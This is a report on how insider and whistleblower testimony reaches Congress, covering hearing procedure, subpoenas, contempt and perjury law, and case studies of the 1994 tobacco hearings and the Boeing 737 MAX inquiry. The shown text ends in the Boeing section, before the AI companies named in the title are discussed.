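# Insider and Whistleblower Testimony Before Congress: Tobacco, Boeing, Facebook and the AI Companies

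## How insider testimony reaches Congress and what Congress can do with it

Committees of the United States Congress gather evidence from people outside government before they write laws, including people who have worked for the companies those laws would govern. Insiders from tobacco companies, Boeing and Facebook have told committees about dangers that, by their account, their employers concealed or tolerated. Since 2024, former employees of artificial intelligence companies have done the same. The results of this testimony have varied widely, partly because of congressional procedure. Procedure determines who gets to speak and what a committee can force a company to hand over, and it leaves the committee little power to act alone on what it hears.

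An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or director with first-hand knowledge of a company's conduct. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, though the law protects only some who do. A chief executive who appears on the company's behalf counts as a company witness, not an insider, even though he or she may know more. Testimony means any statement to a congressional committee, written or spoken, under oath or not.

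Congress depends on insiders because it cannot watch everything itself. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz divided congressional oversight into "police patrols", in which committees look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for citizens and interest groups to report them. The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service still uses the distinction in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026). McCubbins and Schwartz had government agencies in mind, but an engineer who reports on a private employer alerts Congress in much the same way.

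### From first contact to the hearing room

Few insiders begin by testifying. Some first go to a reporter, and committees do take up matters from the press. Others go to a lawyer or straight to congressional staff. The House has an advisory office for this last group, the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds. Its *Whistleblower Best Practices for Working with Congress* recommends hiring an experienced lawyer, then choosing a committee or member by jurisdiction, interest in the subject and past treatment of whistleblowers. It says the insider should agree with the chosen office on how confidential the contact will be and what staff may do with the evidence before going further. The first meeting should be a short summary with a timeline.

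Insiders are advised not to bring documents to a first meeting with congressional staff, but to collect whatever evidence the law allows, describe it without handing over anything barred from release, and give staff a "roadmap" of papers that Congress can request for itself. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working With Whistleblowers* likewise tells staff to avoid asking for documentary evidence at first, and to ask instead how the person learned of the problem and how they might safely confirm it. This caution is needed because an employer may call the copying of files theft, or sue for defamation, and even a meritless suit can wreck a career.

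The advice protects the insider, but it leaves the committee with only a claim and a list of documents. To corroborate the claim with evidence independent of the witness, someone must then obtain the documents, usually from the company, which would rather keep them.

Congress is allowed to receive and use trade secrets and other restricted material, but the person who supplies them may still be in legal trouble. Whether a contract can silence a witness is a separate and harder question, and so is protection from retaliation, which varies by industry. House rules forbid members and staff to reveal a whistleblower's identity publicly without written consent, with some exceptions. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, Congress has no legal duty to act on an insider's allegations or report them to anyone, even when they describe a crime.

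If staff are interested, they interview the person privately. The Congressional Research Service calls informal contacts and voluntary cooperation the "unseen but predominant components of congressional investigations". A committee with the necessary authority can also take a deposition, a private interview under oath with a transcript or recording. In the Congress that began in January 2025, the House gave that authority to every standing committee except Rules, but only some Senate committees have it. Depositions let staff test an accusation against a named person before anyone repeats it on camera, and find out which witnesses have little to add.

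### Who testifies, and how

Nobody has a right to testify. A committee must invite the witness, usually by a letter from the chair, who belongs to the majority party. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) notes that a committee may decide to hear only one side. In most Senate committees, a majority of the minority-party members can insist on at least one day with witnesses of their choosing. They seldom invoke this rule formally because the two parties normally agree on the witness list. The House has a similar rule, but the chair still controls the logistics and decides whether to administer the oath (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

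An insider needs a committee member to sponsor their testimony, and that member usually already has a purpose. A senator promoting a bill, for example, will look for a witness whose story supports it.

The witness submits a written statement at least a day before the hearing under Senate rules, and often earlier. Committees rarely limit its length, so it holds the detail, and the witness gives only a brief summary aloud. In the House, witnesses from outside government must also disclose recent federal grants and contracts, which helps members judge their interests. Each House committee member may then question each witness for five minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015), and a committee can allow longer rounds. Staff often draft the questions, and the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds suggests that insiders can help by ghostwriting some.

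Unlike in a trial, the company under discussion at a hearing has no right to cross-examine the insider or present its own evidence, although a committee may allow either. Members with different priorities question the witness in five-minute turns, which is a weak substitute for cross-examination and suits a vivid accusation better than a technical one. This does not make the testimony unreliable, but a claim can pass through a hearing without anyone having seriously tested it.

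After a hearing, members can send witnesses written questions, called questions for the record. The published hearing may include the answers, along with documents and letters from people who never appeared. For lawyers or regulators who read the record later, this material can matter more than the exchanges that made the news. Senate committees must put a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, according to a companion guide from the Congressional Research Service, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

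House Oversight subcommittees have held "roundtables" that resemble hearings, but witnesses were not required to testify under oath and members could not move to issue subpoenas. *Republicans' Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (Oversight Democrats, 2026), a memo by the committee's Democratic staff, counts five between January and mid-April 2026, including one on artificial intelligence. The memo is partisan, and it attributes the use of roundtables to Republican leaders repeatedly losing votes on subpoenas. But Glenn Grothman, a Republican subcommittee chair, gave a similar explanation at one roundtable, saying there was concern that members of both parties made motions on unrelated topics in the middle of hearings.

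### Subpoenas and contempt

A person may decline an invitation to testify, but a subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents, and refusing one without a valid legal ground can be a crime. Most House committees let the chair issue a subpoena alone. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service, only the homeland security committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair do so without the senior minority member's agreement; other chairs need that agreement or a committee vote. Other members can't issue subpoenas on their own, but a majority of a committee can overrule a reluctant chair. The Oversight Democrats list seven successful motions since July 2025, which produced 18 subpoenas.

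Insiders who want to talk seldom need a subpoena, but one can still help them. Committees sometimes issue a "friendly subpoena" to a willing witness bound by a confidentiality rule, who can then say the law required an answer. Subpoenas to the company matter more, because its emails, test results and internal research can confirm or contradict what the insider has said. If a committee never demands these records, the public has to choose between the insider's account and the company's without them.

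A company generally cannot ask a court to cancel a subpoena in advance. To challenge one, it must refuse to comply and then defend the refusal. An individual may also invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. A committee can then obtain a court order that compels the testimony and bars prosecutors from using it against the witness.

Refusal can lead to contempt of Congress, which the House or Senate can pursue in more than one way:

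| Route | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal contempt | The chamber refers the case to the Justice Department; a conviction carries up to a year in prison and a fine | The department controls prosecution, and punishment may not produce the information |
| Civil enforcement | A chamber or committee asks a federal court to order compliance | It requires a lawsuit, and the House has weaker statutory footing than the Senate |
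| Inherent contempt | The chamber has its own officer arrest and hold the person | Neither chamber appears to have used it since the 1930s |

The case of Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Donald Trump, shows how much criminal contempt depends on the executive branch. The Justice Department under President Joe Biden prosecuted Bannon for defying a House subpoena, and a jury convicted him in 2022. He served four months in prison (Fortune, 2026). The department reversed its position after Trump returned to office, and on April 6, 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the appeals court ruling that had upheld the conviction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Clears Path for DOJ to Erase Bannon Conviction* (2026). That allowed a trial judge to consider dismissing the case. A company with allies in the executive branch might reasonably worry less about a subpoena.

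### The oath and the penalty for lying

Most committees rarely swear in witnesses at hearings on proposed laws, though oaths are more common at investigative hearings. A sworn witness who willfully lies about something material commits perjury if enough members are present at the time, normally two in the House and one in the Senate.

Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers false statements in congressional investigations and reviews, whether or not the speaker is under oath. The maximum prison term is five years, the same as for perjury. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that prosecutors must prove the speaker knew the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out, intended to deceive, and said something capable of influencing the committee, even if it influenced no one. Because the statute covers only investigations and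 reviews, a defendant who made an unsworn false statement at a routine hearing on a bill may be able to argue that it does not apply.

Witnesses can also be charged over written statements. *Memorandum and Order*, by the federal judge Jackson, describes a case in which prosecutors charged Jeffrey Levine with perjury before a House subcommittee in September 1989 and with making a false statement in the written submission he had given its staff beforehand. Prosecutions for lying to Congress are rare, according to the law firm Holland & Knight in *Submitting a False Statement to Congress*. Committees can only refer a suspected lie to the Justice Department, where prosecutors decide whether to bring charges.

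These laws apply to both insiders and company witnesses, but they are easier to enforce against false factual claims than against forecasts. A document can disprove a claim such as "The company ran this test in March and it failed." If a witness says "This product will cause a disaster within ten years," a prosecutor would have to show that the witness did not believe it. The threat of prison therefore adds little credibility to a prediction, even a sincere one.

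### From testimony to consequences

Even when documents confirm an insider's testimony, Congress cannot fine the company or prosecute it for the conduct described. It can punish contempt, but only for defiance of Congress itself. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957) the Supreme Court said that Congress is not "a law enforcement or trial agency", and in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) it repeated that committees may not use subpoenas to try someone for wrongdoing. An investigation must serve a legislative purpose, but courts read that requirement broadly, and a committee need not know in advance what law, if any, will result.

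Testimony therefore has to work through someone else's action or a change in the law. Most people picture a new statute. A witness exposes a gap in the law, a member drafts a bill to close it, both chambers must pass the bill, and the president must normally sign it. Most of the effort comes after the hearing, when the press has left but the company's lobbyists are still working.

A regulator may be quicker than Congress because it can act under laws already in force. A committee can refer evidence to the Justice Department or to an agency, and it can press a slow agency to act. Officials know that committees will call them back to explain themselves and that Congress sets their budgets. Instructions in a committee's report on a spending bill do not bind an agency, but the Congressional Research Service warns that an agency that ignores them may lose money and flexibility the following year.

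Testimony can also help with lawsuits, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can use the public record to learn which documents to demand and which employees to question. The hearing transcript is often more a lead than proof, since courts ordinarily expect the witness to testify again and answer questions from the company's lawyers. Leads can be very valuable. During the Senate's Watergate investigation, the White House adviser John Dean raised the possibility that President Richard Nixon had a taping system. Staff pursued the remark, and another official, Alexander Butterfield, confirmed it. The tapes did far more damage to Nixon than Dean's recollections could have done alone.

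Companies sometimes change their practices without being ordered to, to reassure customers and investors or to head off a law. These changes can be real and fast, but they are also the easiest to reverse, since a company can usually drop a policy it adopted voluntarily.

Two outcomes, legislation and enforcement, are definite enough to compare across industries. Legislation means a statute that Congress or a state legislature has enacted, so a bill that dies in committee does not count. Enforcement means action under existing law by a regulator, prosecutor or state attorney general, such as a suit, fine or settlement. Private lawsuits and voluntary changes by companies count as neither, though they may matter just as much to the people harmed.

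Even a concrete outcome, such as a new law, may owe little to the testimony that came before it. In 2014 Congress passed a law after reports that veterans had died while waiting for care at government hospitals. CNN and other news outlets had reported on the delays, as had the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, and members of both parties had investigated. Crediting the law to a single witness would require showing what that witness added to these reports and investigations. Committees also choose their witnesses, so a chair who already intends to legislate may call an insider to build support, and the hearing is then as much a result of the campaign for the law as a cause of it. Regulators, too, may have opened a case months before the public heard anything.

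Dates alone cannot establish whether testimony influenced a later lawsuit or law. A complaint that quotes documents the insider supplied is much better evidence, as is a statute that adopts a remedy only the witness was pushing. It is as easy to underestimate a hearing's influence as to overestimate it, because a state prosecutor may have learned which file to look for from a hearing that led to no law.

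## Tobacco industry insiders, 1994 to 2009

The tobacco hearings of 1994 are the best-known American case of insiders contradicting their industry before Congress. Enforcement and legislation followed slowly. The states won a settlement worth at least $206 billion in 1998, a federal judge found the companies liable for racketeering in 2006, and Congress put cigarettes under a regulator in 2009. Two former company scientists who testified in 1994 played some part in these results, but mostly through documents and court cases.

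### Seven executives under oath

At the start of 1994, no federal agency controlled what went into a cigarette. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought it might be able to, because the law counts a product as a drug if its maker intends it to affect the body. The surgeon general, the government's chief public health officer, had already reported in 1988 that nicotine was addictive. It was still unclear how much the companies knew and what they intended, and the evidence was in their files and with their employees.

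Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, chaired the House subcommittee on health and was already holding hearings on tobacco. On March 25, 1994, David Kessler, the head of the FDA, told the subcommittee that a company had suppressed a 1983 nicotine study by one of its scientists. Waxman discussed the study at a news conference the following week, and the Los Angeles Times (1994) identified the scientist as Victor DeNoble, formerly of Philip Morris, the country's largest tobacco company. Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive and denied suppressing the results.

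The chief executives of the seven largest tobacco companies testified together under oath on April 14, and each said he believed nicotine was not addictive. William Farone, a former senior scientist at Philip Morris, watched on television. He told The Washington Post Magazine, in *Reengineering the Cig* (1999), that in eight years at the company he had never heard anyone say nicotine was not addictive.

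According to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*, William Campbell of Philip Morris said that nicotine occurs naturally in tobacco and contributes to its taste, that smoking does not intoxicate anyone, and that more than 40 million Americans had quit, most of them without help. He said the FDA's reasoning would make coffee drinkers drug addicts too, and he denied that Philip Morris manipulated nicotine levels. Kessler had pointed out that low-tar cigarettes contained more nicotine relative to their tar, and Campbell replied that filters remove tar more efficiently than nicotine. The heads of Lorillard, American Tobacco and Liggett made much the same case. The executives' denial of addiction relied on an older definition, based on intoxication and physical dependence, that the surgeon general had abandoned in 1988.

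According to SourceWatch's *Privileged and Confidential Presentation to the Board*, Philip Morris's counsel told the directors two weeks before the hearing that bad publicity might make jurors more skeptical of the main defense in injury suits, which was that smokers choose to smoke.

The hearing's most useful results got less attention than the oath. Under pressure from several members, the executives agreed to hand over their animal research, notes and internal memos. James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds tried to hold back trade secrets and was threatened with a subpoena, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994). Members also pressed Campbell to release DeNoble and a colleague, Paul Mele, from the secrecy agreements they had signed at Philip Morris. The company did so, and both men testified two weeks later.

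### The experiments at Philip Morris

DeNoble described the work in *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, a sworn statement for a federal trial a decade later. Philip Morris hired him in 1980 to set up a laboratory in Richmond, Virginia. The company wanted a synthetic substitute for nicotine that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without straining the heart. The whole program was based on the premise that people smoke mainly for nicotine's effect on the brain, and DeNoble said he never heard anyone at the company seriously challenge it.

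The laboratory had to measure how rewarding nicotine was before it could judge a substitute. DeNoble and his colleagues used a standard method called self-administration. Each rat had a tube in a vein and a choice of two levers. One lever did nothing, and the other pumped nicotine into the vein. If a rat kept pressing the nicotine lever more often than the other, nicotine was a "reinforcer", something the animal would work to get.

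Earlier experimenters had used food to get rats started, which made it hard to tell what the animals were working for. DeNoble's team left out the food and delivered each dose in three or four seconds instead of 11 to 13. The rats still pressed for nicotine, and they pressed more often when each dose was smaller. Rats then given mecamylamine, which blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not self-administer nicotine. Rats given hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, kept pressing, so the animals were evidently seeking nicotine's effects on the brain.

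The study used 18 rats and found that nicotine was a weak reinforcer, meaning that rats would not work as hard for it as for cocaine or amphetamine. But rats also work only weakly for alcohol, so the result did not mean that nicotine was only weakly addictive in people. Self-administration alone also cannot prove that a drug is addictive, as DeNoble had told senior managers in memos. In a separate study, the team took nicotine away from rats that had been receiving it regularly, and their behavior did not change. That was the only study managers encouraged DeNoble to publish.

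The laboratory also found that nicotine and acetaldehyde, another chemical in cigarette smoke, could together keep a rat pressing a lever at doses too small to do so separately. Philip Morris gave acetaldehyde a code name, and executives in New York asked which ratio of the two worked best. A colleague of DeNoble's found that the amounts of nicotine and acetaldehyde in existing brands predicted their sales with more than 80 percent accuracy. DeNoble did not know whether the company ever used the finding in a cigarette it sold.

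The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the self-administration paper and scheduled it for September 1983, but in July managers told DeNoble to withdraw it. He had already presented the research in New York, where a senior executive, Ross Millhiser, asked him why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever" for nicotine. In November another executive visited the laboratory, watched the rats and asked whether this meant nicotine was addictive, but a company lawyer told DeNoble not to answer.

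On April 5, 1984, DeNoble's manager told him to shut off the equipment and kill the animals. DeNoble was told that the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation. When he came back the following week to open a safe, the equipment and all the data were gone.

DeNoble soon found another job, but his secrecy agreement had no end date. Philip Morris refused him permission to publish in 1985. He and Mele presented some of the work at two conferences in 1986 anyway. After each one, a company lawyer wrote to DeNoble, the second time threatening action if it happened again. DeNoble and Mele then withdrew the self-administration paper from the journal for a second time. It had not appeared in any journal when DeNoble testified at the later trial.

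FDA investigators contacted DeNoble in about February 1994, and he told them about the agreement. He met Waxman's staff in March and Kessler in early April. By then the subcommittee had a manuscript of the study. Years before, DeNoble had sent a draft outside the company to Jack Henningfield, a fellow researcher who later headed clinical pharmacology research at the government's drug abuse institute. The journal's editor had confirmed that Philip Morris forced the study's withdrawal, according to the Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of 83 study on nicotine*. So when DeNoble and Mele testified on April 28, members already had corroboration for their central claim.

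The two scientists told the subcommittee about the search for a nicotine substitute and the secrecy around it. The Roanoke Times (1994) reported that staff had brought in the rats at night or in the early morning, and that after the scientists left the company, its representatives photographed one of them speaking at a conference. Steve Parrish, a Philip Morris vice president, answered that every industrial laboratory keeps secrets from its competitors.

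Philip Morris was right that the manuscript did not conclude that nicotine was addictive, though the Deseret News reported that it did. Campbell also pointed out that other scientists had already published evidence of nicotine's reinforcing effect, and DeNoble later agreed that at least three earlier papers had dealt with self-administration in rats. The company's denial that it had suppressed the study was much weaker, because on April 14 Campbell had defended its right not to publish it, as the Roanoke Times reported in *Cigarettes* (1994).

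### The Brown and Williamson papers

A much larger leak had already begun at another company, Brown and Williamson. Merrell Williams was a paralegal at a law firm in Louisville, Kentucky, where he handled confidential papers for the company's defense against smokers' lawsuits. About a year after leaving, he told the firm he had copied some of those papers. He returned a box of copies and threatened to seek damages for injuries he blamed on smoking and for the distress of what he had read. The firm sued him in September 1993, and a Kentucky court ordered him to hand over any papers he still had and not to disclose anything.

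The papers got out anyway. Richard Scruggs, a lawyer for people suing tobacco companies, later said he had delivered them to Congress. The first news stories about them appeared on May 7, 1994, and the next day Waxman said on the radio that his subcommittee had documents evidently stolen from a law firm.

In a 1963 memo among the documents, Addison Yeaman, then Brown and Williamson's general counsel, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *Nicotine and addiction. The Brown and Williamson documents* (1995) found that from 1962 to 1984, employees of the company and its British parent had consistently treated nicotine as the reason people used tobacco. Thomas Sandefur, the head of Brown and Williamson, had sworn less than a month before the first stories that he did not believe nicotine was addictive. The documents showed that senior people at the company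 had once considered it addictive, but they could not prove what Sandefur personally believed.

Brown and Williamson then obtained subpoenas ordering Waxman and another subcommittee member, Ron Wyden, to let its lawyers inspect and copy the papers Congress held. The two members relied on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, under which members of Congress "shall not be questioned in any other Place" about their legislative work. District Judge Greene threw out the subpoenas in June, in *Maddox v. Williams* (1994). He added that the papers the company called stolen might also be evidence for a whistleblower's claim that it had hidden the dangers of smoking. If courts accepted the company's argument, he wrote, any firm could hide a public danger by calling the proof stolen.

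The federal appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed with the result in 1995 but disowned some of Greene's comments. The company's lawyer, Kenneth Starr, argued that the company was not suing the two members or accusing them of anything and only wanted to copy its own documents. Judge Silberman (1995), in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams*, rejected this argument. In his view, because the clause forbids questioning, it protects members from having to give evidence at least as strongly as it protects them from being sued. Knowing which papers a committee has would also reveal what it is investigating. Once the protection applied, the court could not consider whether a particular request was too small to be a burden.

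Silberman assumed that the papers were stolen and included privileged communications between the company and its lawyers. That assumption did not help Brown and Williamson, which could not explain how making copies would restore its property or protect its privilege. It had never claimed to lack the originals, and everyone already knew that Scruggs was the source. But Silberman rejected the idea that courts should encourage people to steal for Congress. He left open whether Congress could keep stolen documents if the owner asked for them back, and suggested that members might be prosecuted for knowingly receiving them.

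The D.C. Circuit relied on the decision in 2021 to turn down a private group that wanted to see subpoenas from an impeachment inquiry. Two other federal appeals courts give congressional papers less protection, at least in criminal cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the Speech or Debate Clause* (2017). The rule protects Congress and its files, but it did not shield Williams from the injunction or the lawsuit in Kentucky.

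### Jeffrey Wigand's separate route

Jeffrey Wigand, the most famous tobacco insider, did not testify at the Waxman hearings, though people often assume he did. He was Brown and Williamson's head of research until the company fired him in 1993. The following year he became a confidential informant for the FDA and helped its investigators understand a high-nicotine tobacco that the company had developed. After the FDA had checked his information, Kessler described the tobacco to Waxman's subcommittee in June 1994 without naming Wigand.

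Wigand gave his own sworn account in a November 1995 deposition for Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. This was a harder setting than a hearing because the company's lawyers were present and could object. Wigand had also recorded an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*, but the network's management held it back. CBS feared a multibillion-dollar suit for interfering with his confidentiality agreement, according to a transcript in the Congressional Record (1996). It broadcast the interview in February 1996, after *The Wall Street Journal* had published the deposition.

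Brown and Williamson sued Wigand and hired investigators to look into his life. According to the same broadcast, it also hired a publicist to place damaging stories about him in newspapers. *The Wall Street Journal* examined the material and found "scant evidence" for some of it. This campaign took place while a lawsuit still depended on Wigand's evidence, whereas DeNoble had received two threatening letters eight years before he testified.

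### Congress stalls

Waxman's investigation stopped after Republicans won the House in November 1994 and control of the parent committee passed to Thomas Bliley of Virginia. Bliley represented Richmond, where Philip Morris had its laboratories, and had praised the industry's workers at the April hearing.

Waxman could no longer call hearings or issue subpoenas, but the Speech or Debate Clause still protected what he said on the House floor. In July 1995 he put Philip Morris research papers into the Congressional Record. They described attempts to change the ratio of nicotine to tar. The year before, a Lorillard executive had testified that nicotine and tar levels rise and fall together almost perfectly, and had offered this as proof that nobody manipulated nicotine.

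By early 1996 the Justice Department was investigating whether the seven executives had committed perjury. It closed the inquiry in 1999 without charging any of them. Each had testified only to his own belief, and the two sides disagreed about what "addictive" meant. All seven had left the industry by 1996, according to Truth or Fiction. Five tobacco chief executives were due to testify before the House again in January 1998. By then they had to answer for newly public documents and for admissions by Liggett, one of the original seven companies.

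Congress had its best chance to legislate that same year. In June 1997 the companies, state attorneys general and public health advocates had agreed on a $368.5 billion national settlement. It needed an act of Congress because it would have limited future lawsuits against the industry and given the FDA authority over tobacco. Senator John McCain, a Republican from Arizona, sponsored a version that would have cost the companies more and protected them less. The companies withdrew their support and paid for a large advertising campaign against it. On June 17, 1998, the bill died when its supporters won 57 of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

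### The states, the FDA and the racketeering case

Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* notes that the industry boasted for more than 40 years that it had never lost a case. Earlier plaintiffs had been smokers, and juries tended to blame them for smoking. Mississippi's suit avoided this problem because the plaintiff was a state, which had not chosen to smoke. Other states followed with similar suits.

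Minnesota's suit, also begun in 1994, did the most to open the companies' files. Its lawyers demanded internal documents from the whole industry, and the case made millions of pages public. Even Bliley used his committee's subpoena power to obtain and publish tens of thousands of documents from the case. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a total of roughly $40 billion. On November 23, 1998, the four largest companies settled with the other 46 states. They agreed to pay at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, to restrict some kinds of marketing and to close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group. This agreement did not need Congress's approval because it left out the legal protections and federal powers of the 1997 plan.

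In 1996 the FDA formally claimed authority over cigarettes, relying partly on what it had learned about the companies' nicotine research. DeNoble gave the agency an affidavit after his testimony. Brown and Williamson and others sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that the FDA would have to ban a drug as dangerous as tobacco, while Congress had passed several laws that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale. Evidence that companies intended to deliver nicotine could not give the FDA authority over cigarettes, because that required a statute.

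In 1999 the Justice Department sued the major companies under a racketeering law written mainly for organized crime, claiming that they had conspired for decades to defraud the public about smoking. DeNoble, Wigand and Farone gave evidence for the government. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the government had not met the requirements of the racketeering law or the conditions for the remedies it wanted. The Justice Department had already defeated the companies' request for a jury, so Judge Gladys Kessler decided the case alone.

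Judge Kessler ruled for the government on August 17, 2006 in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006). Her 1,742-page opinion found "overwhelming evidence" that the companies had broken the law, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. She ordered them to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar", to publish corrective statements and to hand over marketing data for ten years, but she did not make them pay damages. The government had first asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court ruled that the law did not allow it. The government then asked for $130 billion for a program to help smokers quit, later reduced to $14.5 billion. After more appeals, the first corrective statements appeared in 2017.

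In June 2009 Congress gave the FDA the authority it had lacked by passing the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which lets the agency regulate how companies make and market cigarettes. The FDA may limit nicotine, but it may not reduce it to zero or ban cigarettes. Waxman, who by then chaired the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, sponsored the bill in the House. Philip Morris supported it, while its main competitors objected that limits on advertising would protect Philip Morris's position as market leader. There is reason to be careful about crediting the insiders with the law, because the industry was no longer united against regulation and the Democrats, who favored regulation, controlled both Congress and the White House.

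### How much the testimony counted

Several of the important events would probably have happened without DeNoble and Mele. The FDA had begun its inquiry before it found DeNoble, and lawyers in Mississippi had started planning the state's lawsuit in 1993. The surgeon general had already established that nicotine was addictive. The two scientists added evidence that Philip Morris had paid for research into nicotine's effects on the brain, seen the results, and stopped its own employees from publishing them.

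The documents had a wider effect than any single witness because they did not depend on anyone's memory or character. Brown and Williamson could attack Williams for theft and Wigand for his private life, but that did not change what Yeaman had written in 1963. The Williams papers came mostly from one company and its parent. State lawsuits opened the other companies' files, and the 1998 settlements and the racketeering ruling made the companies keep publishing documents that came out in litigation. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013), which used the archive, found that the companies still withhold some documents as privileged or as trade secrets.

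The lawsuits also produced nearly all the money, but insiders helped them. Scruggs, who passed the Williams papers to Congress, worked on Mississippi's case, in which Wigand gave his deposition. Insiders gave the state's lawyers an early idea of what the companies' files contained, and the courts could order the companies to hand over the rest.

The clearest link between the 1994 testimony and a legal result is in the racketeering case. The government had to show particular acts that furthered the fraud, such as uses of the mail, and the acts it listed included Philip Morris's 1986 letters warning DeNoble and Mele not to discuss their research. Congress wrote some of Judge Kessler's findings into the 2009 Act, including her finding that the companies had concealed much of their nicotine research. The Act also requires tobacco companies to give the FDA their new research on the health and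 behavioral effects of their products, so a company that ran DeNoble's experiments today could not lawfully withhold the results.

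## Boeing 737 MAX engineers and managers, 2019 to 2026

The tobacco insiders helped show Congress that there was something to investigate. It is harder to say what Boeing's insiders added, because they testified when an inquiry was already under way and documents were arriving. Two nearly new 737 MAX airliners had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee began its inquiry three days after the second crash (DeFazio and Larsen, 2019). It obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs. Congress changed the approval process in 2020.

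### The flight-control software

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines, mounted in a different position, made the plane less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots.

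The plane had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. A false reading could make MCAS push the nose down, and do so again after the pilots corrected it. On Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, MCAS activated more than 20 times. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on March 10, 2019, it activated four times. Pilots could stop it by using two switches to cut power to the tail control, as a crew had done on the same Lion Air plane the day before it crashed. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

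Boeing had a financial reason to play down the new MCAS software. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least six internal Boeing documents mentioned the test, but the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA about it.

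In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours after managers approved the change, Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

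The FAA leaves much of the work of certifying a plane to its manufacturer. Boeing employees known as authorized representatives check designs against federal rules on the agency's behalf, while Boeing pays them. In 2013 one of them accepted a plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. In 2016, after a test flight, a representative raised concerns about repeated MCAS activations and false sensor readings, which were later central to both crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

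The committee learned most of this from company files, but an unnamed whistleblower gave it a November 2016 Boeing survey that helped explain why the representatives kept quiet. Of the respondents, 39 percent had perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Forkner's messages attracted more attention. In March 2017 he wrote that Boeing would "go face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training. That December he boasted that he had "jedi mind tricked" a foreign airline out of additional training. Boeing apologized for these messages and those of other employees when they became public in January 2020. The same month it reversed its position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

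The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report. Boeing and the FAA maintained that the plane's certification had followed the rules. The staff replied that the rules needed to change if a plane that complied with them could crash twice in five months.

### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a manager who had no part in designing the MAX. Pierson (2019), in *Statement of Edward F. Pierson*, told the committee that the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the plane, was in an "alarming state" in 2018. That June he had emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program, to say that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside. He warned that employees were exhausted and that schedule pressure was leading them to bypass established procedures, and he recommended stopping the production line.

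Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but the two men did not meet for more than five weeks. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop work under such conditions, and that Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Pierson retired early that August. After the Lion Air crash, he wrote to Boeing's chief executive and its lawyers, and then to every member of the board. The board did not reply, and the second crash happened less than three weeks after he wrote to them.

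The emails and letters in the official hearing record prove that Pierson gave these warnings. *The Seattle Times* had also reported in September 2018 that the factory was about 31,000 tasks behind schedule. Of these claims, only the remark about profit has no evidence beyond his own account.

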